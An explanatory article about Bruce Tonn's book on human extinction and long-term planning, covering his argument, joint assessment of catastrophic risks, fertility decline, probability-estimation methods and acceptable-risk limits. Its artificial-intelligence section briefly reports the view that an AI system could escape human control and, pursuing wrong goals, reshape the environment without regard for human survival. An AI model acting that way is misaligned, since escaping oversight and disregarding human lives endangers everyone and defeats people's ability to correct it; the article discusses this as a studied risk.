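# Bruce Tonn's book "Anticipation, Sustainability, Futures and Human Extinction"

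## The book, its author and its argument in outline

*Anticipation, Sustainability, Futures and Human Extinction* (2021) is a book by Bruce E. Tonn, a futurist and former professor of public policy, about what humanity must do to survive into the very distant future. Tonn asks what philosophy, policies, institutions and culture would give human beings the best chance of lasting and flourishing, rather than focusing on a single danger such as nuclear war or climate change. He wants humanity to plan for millennia as well as decades.

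Routledge published the book in its series Routledge Research in Anticipation and Futures, edited by Johan Siebers and Keri Facer. The series leans towards the humanities, and its other titles include Brassett and O'Reilly's *A Creative Philosophy of Anticipation* (2021) and a study of nostalgia in American culture. Tonn's book is about 250 pages long, with ten chapters, an epilogue and 19 black-and-white illustrations. The publisher recommends it to philosophers, policy analysts, political scientists, economists, psychologists, planners and theologians.

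### The author

Tonn, born in 1955, holds degrees from Stanford, Harvard and Northwestern universities. In the late 1980s he worked in the Energy Division of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre in Tennessee. He later became a professor of public policy at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, and is now president of Three3 (pronounced "ThreeCubed"), a research non-profit in the same city. According to Public Health Post's author profile *Bruce Tonn*, Three3's best-known work concerns the health and other side benefits of programmes that make low-income homes more energy-efficient, and the book is on "a completely different topic".

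Tonn's interest in the far future predates his non-profit work. He has written about very long-term planning since the 1980s, mostly in the academic journal *Futures*, where he has also been a consulting editor. Spacing, a Canadian magazine about cities, reported that he urged young planners in a keynote address to think hundreds, thousands and even tens of thousands of years ahead. The conference had proposed a horizon of one century. *APF Foresight Evaluation Task Force Report* (Gardner, Abdullah and colleagues, 2022) lists him as a member of a group on how to evaluate foresight work.

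### Basic concepts

Human extinction, in the plain sense, is the death of every human being with no descendants left. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, warns that the phrase has several meanings that can lead to conflicting conclusions about which future would be best. Torres also separates going extinct, which may be terrible for those who live through it, from being extinct. Whether the resulting absence of people is bad is a further question. Both points are relevant to Tonn. One of the obligations for which he cites his own book is to protect the essential nature of what it means to be human. A line of descendants could survive without that nature, so he apparently wants to preserve more than biological continuity.

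An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, in wider definitions, of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Global catastrophic risk is a related term for worldwide disasters that governments and private bodies together could not control, most of which would leave survivors. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh loosely sorts the possible causes of extinction into external threats, such as an asteroid impact, and human-made ones, such as war. He adds that any event extreme enough to end the species must be either historically very improbable or unprecedented. Writers on the subject therefore lack the usual record of past cases from which to estimate how often such events occur.

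Futures studies is the systematic study of possible, probable and desirable futures. Its practitioners do not normally claim to predict the future. A guide for Australian civil servants (APS Reform, 2024) recommends basing present-day policy on several plausible scenarios considered side by side, and also calls the method "strategic foresight". *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction* (Tonn and Tonn, 2025), an article by Bruce Tonn and the physician Christopher Tonn, defines the field as the holistic analysis of trends to understand continuity and change.

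Anticipation means looking ahead to possible events and acting on them before they happen. A forecast that nobody acts on is not anticipation in this sense. The article *Anticipation*, which sets out a research programme on the subject, links it to the design of a "prepared society" and to resilience in unpredictable surroundings. Acting early is essential in the case of human extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

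Sustainability has been linked to future people since at least 1987, when the Brundtland Commission, a United Nations body, included them in its definition of sustainable development. Knudsen, Ahlqvist and Taylor report in *Defining Future Generations* that five central international documents on sustainable development mention future generations 42 times but never define the term. They asked foresight specialists what it should entail in law-making. Of 65 respondents, 57 per cent chose "future people whose lives will be significantly affected by our decisions", which sets no date, while 5 per cent chose children and young people already alive. The panel was hand-picked and Finns were overrepresented, so the percentages do not represent the profession, but they do show that foresight specialists can use the same phrase for groups centuries apart. Tonn's time horizon is far longer than that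 of most of these answers, since he wants people to anticipate threats to the sustainability of civilisation over millennia.

### The argument, chapter by chapter

The public sources for the book's content are its chapter list, the publisher's general description, an abstract of the ninth chapter, and the 2025 article, in which Tonn restates some of the obligations and cites the book for them. His earlier papers show how he came to these subjects, but they are weaker evidence of what the book says because he had years to revise what he wrote in them.

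The third chapter, "Existential Risks", follows an introduction and "A Serendipitous Trip Through Future Time". According to the publisher's summary, Tonn argues that all existential risks need to be assessed jointly, since treating climate change, pandemics and other dangers separately would miss the overall risk. He also wants the assessment to span millennia. A simple calculation, which is not from the book, shows why both demands matter. Suppose the combined chance of extinction from all sources is one in ten thousand each year and stays constant. The probability of extinction is then about 10 per cent over a thousand years and about 63 per cent over ten thousand. A yearly risk that looks negligible to a government with a four-year term is therefore decisive over the periods that interest Tonn. The total risk is what matters, and each danger adds to it. Dangers may also worsen one another,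 a point Tonn and Tonn make in 2025 when they write of lesser risks that compound when chained together.

The title of the fourth chapter, "Our Fate is in Our Hands", states a claim that the argument needs at this point. People can have a duty to prevent extinction only if their actions affect whether it happens. If the main threats were wholly beyond human influence, the chapters on risk would end in resignation, and Tonn would have nothing to ask of anyone in the later chapters.

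Tonn then moves from risk to ethics. The fifth chapter is "Why We Should Care About Future Generations", and according to the publisher's description, he takes up the more basic question of why humanity should even want to thrive into the distant future. The sixth, "Twelve Perpetual Obligations", turns this concern into a list of duties. The word "perpetual" suggests that the duties fall on every generation and that no single generation could discharge them for good. Preventing extinction is one of them, and Tonn and Tonn name three others.

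The seventh chapter, "Frameworks and Tools for Actions-Oriented Futures Policy Making", and the eighth, "Anticipatory Institutions and Perpetual Organizations", apply the duties to government. Two of Tonn's claims, as given in the publisher's description, belong to this part of the book. He wants decision-making about the future to have a lasting place in society, and he argues that it must come before everyday policy when humanity is in great peril. A state could make this decision-making permanent by setting up an advisory office that ministers are free to ignore, but giving it precedence would require somebody with the authority to judge that the peril is great enough and to override ordinary politics when it is.

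Permanent institutions would still depend on people willing to support them, and the ninth chapter, "Passing Through a Socio-Cultural Singularity", addresses this need. Tonn argues that humanity must go through such a singularity within the next thousand years to avoid cascading global catastrophes. The phrase plays on the "technological singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines transform the world beyond prediction. Tonn means a deep change in society and culture, extending to governance, economics, religion and psychology, in which technology is important but is not the essential part. The book closes with a tenth chapter, "Futures Thoughts", and an epilogue.

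The publisher's description presents the institutional proposals as top-down and the changes in psychology and culture as bottom-up support for them. Tonn used the same terms four years later. The 2025 article, which he co-wrote, compares the bottom-up work of doctors, who protect life one patient at a time, with the top-down approach of futurists. It argues that futurists need doctors' help because people struggle to imagine futures more than a few years away, and because thinking about the death of humanity makes them anxious, much as thinking about their own does. People may also fear losing income and comfort for the sake of strangers in the unimaginably distant future. If Tonn and Tonn are right, an institution for the far future would face reluctant voters from the start, which would explain why the book wants cultural change to support its institutions. Relying on cultural change also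 makes the plan harder to carry out, because no government can legislate what people fear or can imagine.

A reader can accept some steps of Tonn's argument and reject others. One may agree that risks need a joint assessment but doubt that anyone owes much to people living ten thousand years from now. Another may accept all the obligations but think that today's institutions, if reformed, could meet them. Tonn's case for a transformed culture therefore depends on both the ethics and the factual claim that lesser reforms would fail.

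### From 500-year planning to the book

Most of these themes appear in Tonn's papers long before 2021. *Philosophical Aspects of 500-Year Planning* (Tonn, 1988), which he later dated to 1987, described a class of environmental problems that are highly uncertain and threaten the world's societies over very long periods. Tonn argued that planners needed a sound philosophical foundation before they could choose methods for such problems, and he looked for ways to tell whether present generations were meeting their obligations to future ones. The book also puts ethics before planning tools.

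During the 1990s he turned to the design of government. He proposed a "court of generations" as an amendment to the US Constitution in 1991 and published a design for future-oriented government in 1996. His paper "Transcending Oblivion" followed in 1999. He also extended his planning horizon, from 500 years in the first paper to 1,000 in a 2004 paper on integrated planning.

In *Futures sustainability*, Tonn (2007) combined his earlier ideas into a single strategy that is recognisably an early form of the book's ninth chapter. He set out three fundamental principles for very long-term policy, assessed the threats to each, and proposed integrated planning in response. He also argued that civilisation would have to pass through "the mythic 'singularity'" on the way, with significant changes in economic, political and social theory and organisation.

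Extinction became central to Tonn's work in 2009. In *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (2009), he used three obligations to derive a numerical limit on the extinction risk that a generation may permit. He and Donald MacGregor also introduced a special issue of *Futures* on extinction with *Are we doomed?* (2009) and contributed an extinction scenario, *A singular chain of events* (2009). In *Human extinction risk and uncertainty* (2014), Tonn and Stiefel asked how drastically societies should act when the probability of extinction is uncertain, and distinguished six levels of action, from doing nothing to an extreme war footing.

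The book's closest forerunner is Tonn's *Philosophical, institutional, and decision making frameworks for meeting obligations to future generations* (2018), a fourteen-page article in *Futures*. The book's fifth to eighth chapters cover the subjects named in the article's title, in a slightly different order: the philosophy of obligation, methods of decision and institutions. In the article, Tonn cites 26 of his own earlier works, written alone or with co-authors, along with moral philosophy by Derek Parfit and Tim Mulgan, the psychology of judgement under uncertainty by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, mathematical work on imprecise probabilities, and writings by Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil on the technological singularity. The most visible addition in the book's chapter plan is a full chapter on cultural change, a theme that goes back to the 2007 paper.

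Knudsen and colleagues searched seven futures journals and found 78 articles on future generations. Interest surged in the late 1990s, declined, and has recently revived. Many of the earlier articles were about moral obligation, whereas most of the recent ones are about how to represent future people in democratic institutions. They single out Tonn as a notable exception who connects the two, using his 2018 article as their example. His plan for the book fits that judgement, with two chapters on ethics and two on policy and institutions.

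### Reception

The book has no known published reviews. Knudsen and colleagues cite it once, without discussing its argument. They cite it together with the 2018 article as an example of the literature on existential risks that has helped bring future generations to political attention. Tonn himself makes the fullest use of the book in print, in the 2025 article for doctors.

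## Which events could end humanity and how likely they are

Chapters two to four of the book cover future time, existential risks and humanity's influence over its own fate. The publisher's description gives climate change and pandemics as examples of the risks that Tonn wants people to assess jointly. His 2007 paper on "futures sustainability", his term for sustainability pursued over tens of thousands of years or more, lists many more dangers and is the best public guide to his thinking on them.

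### The threats

In the 2007 paper, Tonn grouped the threats by what they would destroy. Some endanger life on Earth as a whole. People cause many of these by clearing habitats, overhunting and overfishing, releasing industrial waste, spreading invasive species and warming the climate. Others are natural, including volcanic eruptions, asteroids and small changes in the Sun's output. Tonn thought the long-term danger to other species came mostly from extreme climate change. Rapid cooling, for example, could spread ice over most of the planet and reduce the oxygen in the air.

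Tonn wrote that these dangers also threaten people if one believes that a mass extinction of other species would lead to human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review of extinction causes cites a literature survey that found growing scepticism about this link. According to the survey, civilisation would survive unless there were something as extreme as the loss of 90 per cent of biodiversity.

Humans also have weaknesses of their own. They vary less genetically than many other species, so few people might be able to resist an exceptionally virulent germ. Long-lasting chemicals that interfere with hormones may damage human reproduction. People are able and willing to kill each other in large numbers. Tonn added a runaway "nano-fabricator" (a tiny machine that nobody could stop), a physics experiment that destroys the planet, collective suicide, and a slow decline because people decide not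 to have children.

Tonn separately listed the threats to "transcending oblivion", his term for life from Earth settling elsewhere before the Sun destroys the planet. Humanity could survive for a very long time and still lose this chance, for example by using up concentrated energy sources or losing its scientific knowledge. He argued that people have about 1,000 years to build sustainable societies, and that technological civilisation will probably collapse if they fail. Such a collapse would at first be an existential risk only in the wider sense. It would become fatal much later, when the Sun destroyed the planet and the survivors' descendants had no means of leaving.

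### Chains of events

Tonn wanted people to study the threats together, as sequences of events. One reason was that, as he argued in 2007, probably few if any of the dangers on his list could cause extinction by themselves. A nuclear war would be unlikely to kill every person on the planet, and large numbers of healthy people could go into quarantine during a deadly epidemic. But the survivors of one disaster may be fewer, poorer and less able to cope with the next, so an event that a healthy civilisation could withstand might kill the rest. Someone who studied each danger separately would find little risk of extinction from any of them and could wrongly conclude that humanity was safe.

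Tonn and MacGregor illustrated the idea in 2009 with a scenario in three stages. First, catastrophes severely reduce the population within a few years. Civilisation and technology then regress, and more people die. Finally, global environmental changes strike people who are no longer prepared for them.

*The Race for Evolutionary Success* (2012), which Tonn wrote with Dorian Stiefel, retells the story in more detail. The rich retreat into enclaves and destroy the technology outside, which the poor could have used to threaten them. The enclaves die out because their inhabitants become too old to have children and human cloning fails. Resources outside the enclaves continue to collapse. After a series of natural disasters, the planet cools rapidly and the sea level falls. Newly exposed rock oxidises, removing oxygen from the air, and the last humans suffocate. Tonn and MacGregor date the last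 death to no later than the year 3000.

The futurist Goux-Baudiment (2009) argued similarly in *Tomorrow will die*, published in the same issue of *Futures*, that almost no single event could end the species but a chain of events might. The geological record gives this idea some support. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, some past mass extinctions were probably so severe because several stresses reinforced one another. For instance, the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago hit a world already under stress from huge volcanic eruptions. He adds that after a nuclear war, humanity might lack the resources to divert an asteroid. An assessment of asteroids alone would miss this danger if it assumed a working space industry.

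Interactions between threats make extinction more likely than separate assessments would suggest, but still not likely. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks total extinction would be very hard to bring about, even for several threats combined. Tonn was also cautious in 2012. *The Race for Evolutionary Success* calls the 2009 scenario "a long chain of unlikely events" and concludes only that it could plausibly lead to a major decline in population.

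Assessing threats jointly is also difficult in practice because there are so many possible sequences. Fifteen threats can form 2,730 sequences of three and 360,360 sequences of five. Analysts can study only a few of these, and they may leave out the ones that matter.

The probability of even one sequence of disasters is hard to estimate because it depends heavily on how strongly each disaster leads to the next, and there is little evidence about that for unprecedented disasters. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. A sequence of five steps has a probability of one in 100,000 if each step has a probability of 10 per cent, but one in 32 if each has a probability of 50 per cent.

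Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe two sets of estimates of the risk that experiments on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both sets came from the same model, which had only two steps, an infection in a laboratory and a failure of biosecurity, yet they differed by a factor of more than ten million. Tonn and MacGregor's scenario has many more steps, so any figure for it would be even less reliable. The scenario is more useful for finding places where people could interrupt the sequence, such as the loss of technology in its second stage.

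### Artificial intelligence

Tonn's 2007 paper includes nanotechnology and physics experiments in its section on threats, but not artificial intelligence (AI). Tonn and Tonn also leave AI out of their 2025 examples, which are nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and biological terrorism. They describe the full list of risks as long, so the omission does not mean that they dismiss AI. The book's chapter titles and publisher's description do not mention AI, and no passage on it could be found, so public sources do not show what the book says about it. Tonn knew some of the relevant literature, since his 2018 article cites Vinge and Kurzweil on the technological singularity.

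ÓhÉigeartaigh gives AI a much larger place. He writes that it could contribute to a global catastrophe by making war more destructive, by speeding up dangerous science, and by escaping human control. He links the loss of control most directly to extinction, since a highly capable system with the wrong goals might change the environment without regard for human survival. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at one in six, with most of that risk coming from AI. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome. Many research leaders consider such outcomes highly unlikely. The estimates rest largely on judgement, and Beard and colleagues found that every source on AI in their 2020 review relied at least partly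 on subjective opinion.

AI matters to Tonn's argument because it may be an exception to the claim that few threats could cause extinction alone. An asteroid strikes once and leaves survivors time to recover, whereas an AI system that can plan might continue to harm them. If so, assessing the threats together would still be valuable, but AI could deserve far more attention than the others.

### Falling fertility

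Low fertility could also end humanity without a second disaster. Tonn and Tonn argue that extinction will surely follow if the global rate drops below 2.1 children per woman and never rebounds. At 2.1, the replacement level, each generation is about as large as the one before. The level is slightly above two mainly because more boys than girls are born, and partly because some children die before they can become parents. The article gives global rates of 2.3 for 2021 and 2.2 for 2024, both just above replacement. Many countries were well below it, including Japan at 1.4 and South Korea at 1.1.

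A simple calculation, which is not Tonn's, shows how long extinction would take. If the whole world had Japan's rate, each generation would be 1.4/2.1, or two thirds, the size of the last. Starting from 8 billion people, the population after *n* generations would be:

8,000,000,000 × (2/3)ⁿ

The population would fall to roughly 140 million after 300 years, 11,000 after 1,000 years, and one person after about 1,700 years, or 56 generations, assuming 30-year generations. The timing is very sensitive to the fertility rate. At 2.0 children per woman, the same decline would take about 14,000 years.

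The weak point is the assumption that fertility never recovers. A rate of 1.4 would have to last longer than the time since the fall of the western Roman Empire, despite every change in religion, economics and medicine. It would also have to hold in every group. Suppose that 1 per cent of people belong to communities that average 2.5 children, and that their descendants do the same while everyone else averages 1.4. These communities would outnumber the rest of humanity after about eight generations, and the world's population would soon start to grow again. This recovery depends on children following their parents' example, which many might not do.

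The cause of the decline also matters, because people who choose small families can choose differently later, whereas a chemical that made people infertile everywhere would affect large and small families alike. Tonn and Tonn mention personal choice, hormone-disrupting chemicals and age. They suggest that egg freezing and in vitro fertilisation could help with some infertility. ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees that research has linked hormone-disrupting chemicals to falling fertility but thinks it premature to call them an extinction threat.

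In 2012 Tonn's *The Race for Evolutionary Success* listed slower population growth and falling fertility among the hopeful trends, because fewer people would put less pressure on other species. By 2025 he was treating low fertility as an extinction risk. These views are compatible, since a smaller population could reduce some dangers and increase others. Tonn and Tonn expect ageing societies to have less tax revenue, strained health services and more risk-averse politics. Such societies might be worse at handling a pandemic or a war. Low fertility may therefore be more dangerous in combination with other events than as a cause of extinction by itself.

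### Estimating the probability

Researchers have the best evidence on natural threats. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. That is about 0.1 per cent over a millennium. The estimate does not allow for the fragility of modern civilisation, and this objection fits Tonn's concern with interactions. Past survival can also mislead because of what Beard and colleagues call the "anthropic shadow". Nobody would be here to record a disaster that had wiped out humanity, so the historical record can make such disasters look rarer than they are.

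No comparable record exists for new human-made dangers. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, observed that many people called the risk of extinction high but that none had based their estimates on a rigorous method. They compared seven methods that might do better:

- **Simple elicitation:** an assessor thinks about the evidence as a whole and gives a probability.
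- **Whole evidence Bayesian:** the assessor divides the risk into separate threats, estimates each, and updates the figures as evidence arrives.
- **Evidential reasoning:** the assessor judges how far each piece of evidence supports survival or extinction, and then combines the judgements.
- **Bayesian networks:** a diagram links events that affect one another and gives a probability for each link.
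- **Influence modelling:** the model draws on environmental scans, which are broad searches for relevant trends.
- **Elicitation with scenarios:** the assessor imagines different ways in which humanity might end before estimating how many possible futures include extinction.
- **Possible-worlds modelling:** this is the most computationally demanding of the new methods they considered.

Tonn and Stiefel judged the methods by the effort they required, their ability to include scientific estimates, transparency, credibility with policy-makers and several other criteria. They recommended combining the methods.

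Evidential reasoning uses a lower and an upper probability to bound how likely an event is when the evidence does not justify a single figure. Beard and colleagues give the example of evidence that people adapt well to environmental change. An assessor might decide that it gives 30 per cent support to humanity surviving the next 1,000 years and 10 per cent to extinction, with the remaining 60 per cent supporting neither. The lower probability of extinction is then 10 per cent, and the upper probability is 70 per cent, the sum of the support for extinction and the uncommitted 60 per cent.

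More evidence can narrow the range. Suppose a second, independent piece of evidence gives the same support. Under Dempster's rule, a common formula for combining such judgements, the lower probability rises to about 14 per cent and the upper falls to about 52 per cent. The range would still be wide, but decision-makers could see from it how much the assessor does not know, which they could not see from a single estimate of, say, 30 per cent. In their 2014 paper, Tonn and Stiefel used patterns of lower and upper probabilities over 1,000 years to consider which of six levels of action society should take. Even the lower figure in this example is far above 10⁻²⁰, the limit Tonn proposed in 2009 for acceptable risk.

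Beard and colleagues endorsed most of Tonn and Stiefel's recommendations and found no single best way to measure existential risk. They liked that whole evidence Bayesian assessment, evidential reasoning and scenarios make an assessor's reasoning visible, but nobody had yet applied any of the three well in this field. They rated Bayesian networks highly for dealing with uncertainty. These networks suit chains of events because they can show how one event changes the probability of another, but they are hard to build, and their results depend heavily on initial assumptions when evidence is scarce. Beard and colleagues also wanted wider use of the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers.

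Combining methods is sensible because each has different weaknesses, and a disagreement between two methods can reveal a hidden assumption. Agreement is less informative if both methods use the same experts' guesses. For extinction over 1,000 years, the methods may be better at showing where people disagree than at producing a number governments could rely on.

### What people expect

In *Beliefs about human extinction*, Tonn (2009) reported that 45 per cent of almost 600 respondents to a web survey believed humans would become extinct. Many of these thought it could happen within 500 to 1,000 years, while others put it at least 5,000 years away. Secular people were more likely than Protestants to expect extinction. Older people and those who thought humans have little control over their future were also more likely to expect it. The finding about control suggests a difficulty for the book's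 fourth chapter, "Our Fate is in Our Hands", because the people most willing to accept the danger may also doubt that they can prevent it.

The respondents appear to be the 572 people from 24 countries described in *Cognitive representations of the future* (Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad, 2006). Tonn and Conrad (2007) explain in *Thinking About the Future* that they emailed the survey to their contacts and to mailing lists in early 2004 and asked people to pass it on. Three quarters of the respondents were from the United States, and almost 45 per cent had a postgraduate degree. They acknowledge that the percentages do not describe any wider population, but argue that the relationships between answers are more dependable. However, Tonn found in 2009 that people who were better at imagining the future were more likely to expect extinction, whereas Tonn and Conrad had found that those who expected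 extinction imagined the future less clearly, although that result was statistically weak. The papers used different statistical models, which may explain the conflict.

The question, whether "humankind will become extinct", also had no time limit, so someone thinking of the next century and someone thinking of the death of the Sun could both answer yes. Newer surveys are also ambiguous. Nearly a third of 1,409 US respondents believed the world would end in their lifetime, according to *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a University of British Columbia news article. Matthew Billet, who led the research, told the German broadcaster DW that some people mean human extinction by this, while others mean the collapse or transformation of civilisation.

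Such answers are evidence of what people expect, not of how likely extinction is, but they do bear on whether the public would support efforts to prevent it. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* found, in five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, that people regard preventing extinction as a priority for society. That is more encouraging for Tonn than his own view, in the 2025 article, that it is hard to make people take the threat seriously.

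## What is owed to future generations and how much extinction risk is acceptable

People have a duty to act on a risk of extinction only if they owe something to those who would otherwise have lived, or to something else that extinction would destroy. Tonn addresses this in chapters 5 and 6 of the book. Public descriptions of the book do not give his reasons for caring about future people, but his articles contain several.

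### Reasons to care about the distant future

In 2007 Tonn argued that humans must take "universal responsibility" for "Earth-life", meaning all life that comes from this planet, because they can foresee disasters and plan for them. The animals that died after the asteroid impact 66 million years ago could do neither, and he thought no supernatural being would do this for humans.

However, people who can preserve something have a duty to do so only if it is worth preserving or if they owe it to somebody. In an earlier article, whose abstract appears in P2P Foundation's *Maintaining Earth-Life into the Distant Future*, Tonn simply assumed that humans have an obligation to maintain Earth-life, even after the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

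Tonn and Tonn appealed to harm instead. Doctors promise to do no harm, and they treat patients whoever they are. Tonn and Tonn thought the equivalent for futurists is to encourage people to meet their obligations to future generations, and that extinction would be the ultimate harm. The argument starts from a principle most people already accept, but it is unclear whom extinction would harm apart from the people alive when it happens.

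They also cite the political philosopher John Rawls for the view that a just society must concern itself with at least the next two generations. Two generations cover about 60 years, whereas Tonn wants people to plan for millennia. One could try to extend Rawls's view across that time by having each generation look after the next two. This might preserve good schools or fair courts, which every generation can renew. It works less well for slow dangers, because people could bury waste that leaks after 500 years without failing their own grandchildren. Tonn therefore needs duties owed directly to people in the distant future.

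### The perpetual obligations

Tonn and Tonn cite four of the book's twelve obligations: to prevent human extinction, to leave behind sustainable societies and systems of production, to protect what is essential to being human, and to maintain options for future generations to explore "their own paths through time and space". The other eight do not appear in public sources.

Two of the four duties could conflict. If a future generation wanted to redesign its own bodies and minds, the duty to keep options open would favour letting it do so, while the duty to protect human nature may favour stopping it, or at least not developing the technology.

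In 2007 Tonn was relaxed about such changes. He used *Homo sapiens* to include any successor species, and thought people were more likely to engineer "transhumans" than to evolve naturally into something new. He wanted intelligent life to continue, whatever its form. Either he changed his mind before writing the book, or the essence he wants to protect is something transhumans could share.

### Three principles and the end of the Earth

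The 2007 paper has a shorter list. Tonn proposed three principles of futures sustainability:

- ensure the survival of Earth-life into the distant future;
- ensure the survival of *Homo sapiens* into the distant future;
- protect the potential of Earth-life to transcend oblivion.

Tonn put Earth-life first because species depend on one another for food and oxygen, so the collapse of enough ecosystems could cause extinctions worldwide. He wanted people to protect working ecosystems but let their composition change, because continents will drift, ocean currents will shift, and life that cannot evolve would be less likely to survive these changes.

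Transcending oblivion would take a very long time. Tonn estimated that probes might need from several thousand to hundreds of thousands of years to find another habitable planet, and that settling it could take thousands more. If the settlers succeeded, the survival of Earth-life would no longer depend on the Sun. He compared keeping this option open in the meantime to not eating one's seed corn.

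This goal is easier to reject than the other two, because someone may care about people and animals without thinking that life as such must continue for as long as the universe allows. The four obligations known from the book all concern people. None mentions other species or the death of the Sun, although the phrase about "time and space" leaves room for settling other planets. The eight unknown obligations may cover other species and the Sun's death.

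### Would other life be better off without humans?

If Earth-life comes first, human extinction could in principle be a good thing. Tonn accepted this. He wrote that if humans cannot change their behaviour, Earth-life would be better off if they died out soon and left time for another intelligent species to evolve. To decide whether to hope for this, he compared three probabilities:

- p₁, the chance that humans avoid extinction and transcend oblivion;
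- p₂, the chance that intelligent life evolves again if humans die out;
- p₃, the chance that the new species succeeds.

Early extinction is preferable only if p₂ × p₃ is greater than p₁. Tonn gave no figures, but if, for example, p₁ is 0.2, p₂ is 0.5 and p₃ is 0.3, extinction would reduce the chance of success from 20 per cent to 15 per cent. Extinction would be better only if p₃ exceeded 0.4, making the new species more than twice as likely to succeed as humans. Tonn thought it very hard to justify believing that a new species would have such an advantage, because it could as easily be worse than humans as better. He also doubted that intelligence would evolve again in time. If only bacteria survived, they might have just a few hundred million years before the Earth became uninhabitable.

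Tonn's comparison leaves out the possibility that humans fail and another intelligent species evolves afterwards. If humans did not reduce that species' chances, the total chance of success with human survival would be 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.15), or 32 per cent. Survival would then always be better, because humans would add an extra attempt.

The case for extinction therefore depends on how much damage humans would do before failing. They might burn the fossil fuels, kill off the animals most likely to evolve intelligence, or use up much of the remaining time. Tonn's formula in effect assumes the worst case, in which human failure ends all later chances. If p₃ were 0.6, early extinction would offer a 30 per cent chance of success. Human survival would offer 20 per cent if people ruined every later chance, but 32 per cent if they only halved the chance of later success. The argument for survival is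 thus stronger than Tonn made it.

The argument is also narrow, because the formula depends only on whether life eventually escapes the dying Sun and gives no weight to the deaths of eight billion people. Tonn mentioned that people have "selfish reasons" to survive, and these will matter more to most readers.

### A limit on extinction risk

Even a generation that accepts a duty to prevent extinction cannot reduce the risk to zero, so it needs to know how much risk is acceptable. In 2009 Tonn derived limits on this risk from three criteria: fairness, unfinished business and maintaining options. All the limits were at or below 10⁻²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. The abstract of his paper does not define the criteria, show the calculation or give the period the figure covers.

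In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2002) separately derived a similarly small limit from a moral premise. He asked how unlikely the destruction of the Earth must be before physicists may run a collider experiment. He started from British guidelines for nuclear waste, which required operators to keep reducing the risk to the most exposed people until it was below one in a million per year. An accident covered by these guidelines might kill about five people. Killing all six billion people then alive would be about a billion times worse, so a consistent limit would be roughly 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

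Kent then added future people. If the population stays at 10 billion for the next billion years and each person lives 100 years, there will be 10¹⁷ lives. That is 10 million times the number he started with, and it lowers the limit to 10⁻²² per year.

The table compares these limits with published estimates of the risk. The yearly figures for the longer periods assume that the risk is constant.

| Limit or estimate | Event | Stated period | Probability per year |
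|---|---|---|---|
| Tonn, 2009 limit | Human extinction | None in the abstract | 10⁻²⁰ or less, if the period is a year |
| Tonn, 2007 example | Human extinction | "At any time" | 10⁻¹⁰, if the period is a year |
| Kent, living people only | Destruction of the Earth | One year | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Kent, with future people | Destruction of the Earth | One year | 10⁻²² |
| Natural causes, in ÓhÉigeartaigh | Human extinction | One year | Below 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
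| 2008 expert survey, in ÓhÉigeartaigh | Human extinction | Until 2100 | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Toby Ord, in ÓhÉigeartaigh | Existential catastrophe | A century | 2 × 10⁻³ |

Tonn offered the 2007 figure of one in 10 billion only to illustrate how a limit could work. If both of his figures refer to the same period, the 2009 limit is 10 billion times stricter. The survey put the risk of extinction before 2100 at 19 per cent. Ord's one in six also includes catastrophes that leave survivors, so his figure for extinction alone would be lower. ÓhÉigeartaigh warns that both estimates are subjective. Even so, humanity would meet a yearly limit of 10⁻²⁰ only if they were more than 10¹⁷ times too high.

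This makes a claim in Tonn's related article, *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction*, puzzling. According to its abstract, humanity is nowhere close to meeting most of his ethical standards on extinction, but it does meet the one for human extinction, "by chance, not by design". Asteroids alone cast doubt on the claim that it meets this standard. Kent cites an estimate that an asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per year. A yearly limit of 10⁻²⁰ would therefore require the chance that such an impact kills everyone to be below one in a trillion. Some scholars do expect survivors, but hardly with that much confidence.

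### Whether anyone could apply the limit

Nobody could verify that humanity meets the 10⁻²⁰ standard. Past survival cannot show it, because the evidence would have to cover around 10²⁰ years and the universe is less than 14 billion years old. A theoretical argument could not verify it either, because the chance of a mistake in any argument about extinction is far greater than 10⁻²⁰.

The collider debate shows how hard the task is even for one well-defined danger. Physicists asked whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States could create a particle that would consume the Earth. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. One group used this fact to calculate upper bounds on the risk over ten years, which Kent reports ranged from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻¹¹, depending on the assumptions. The true risk may well have been zero,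 but even the lowest bound was two billion times 10⁻²⁰, and there is no comparably good evidence for limiting estimates of the risk from pandemics or wars.

In 2007 Tonn suggested that people should devote more resources to survival when the risk of extinction is above the acceptable limit and fewer when it is below. A limit of 10⁻²⁰ is a poor guide to spending, because nobody can show that the risk is below it. People would always have to devote more, with no indication of how much. The six levels of action that Tonn and Stiefel later distinguished are more practical in this respect.

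A strict limit is more useful for new risks that people can choose not to take. Kent considered the objection that limits like his are "impossibly Utopian" and would stop all progress. He replied that regulators already work with limits of one in a million, and that more research before an experiment could often greatly reduce the possible risk. He also rejected the view that an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids. The much larger number of deaths from natural causes would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year.

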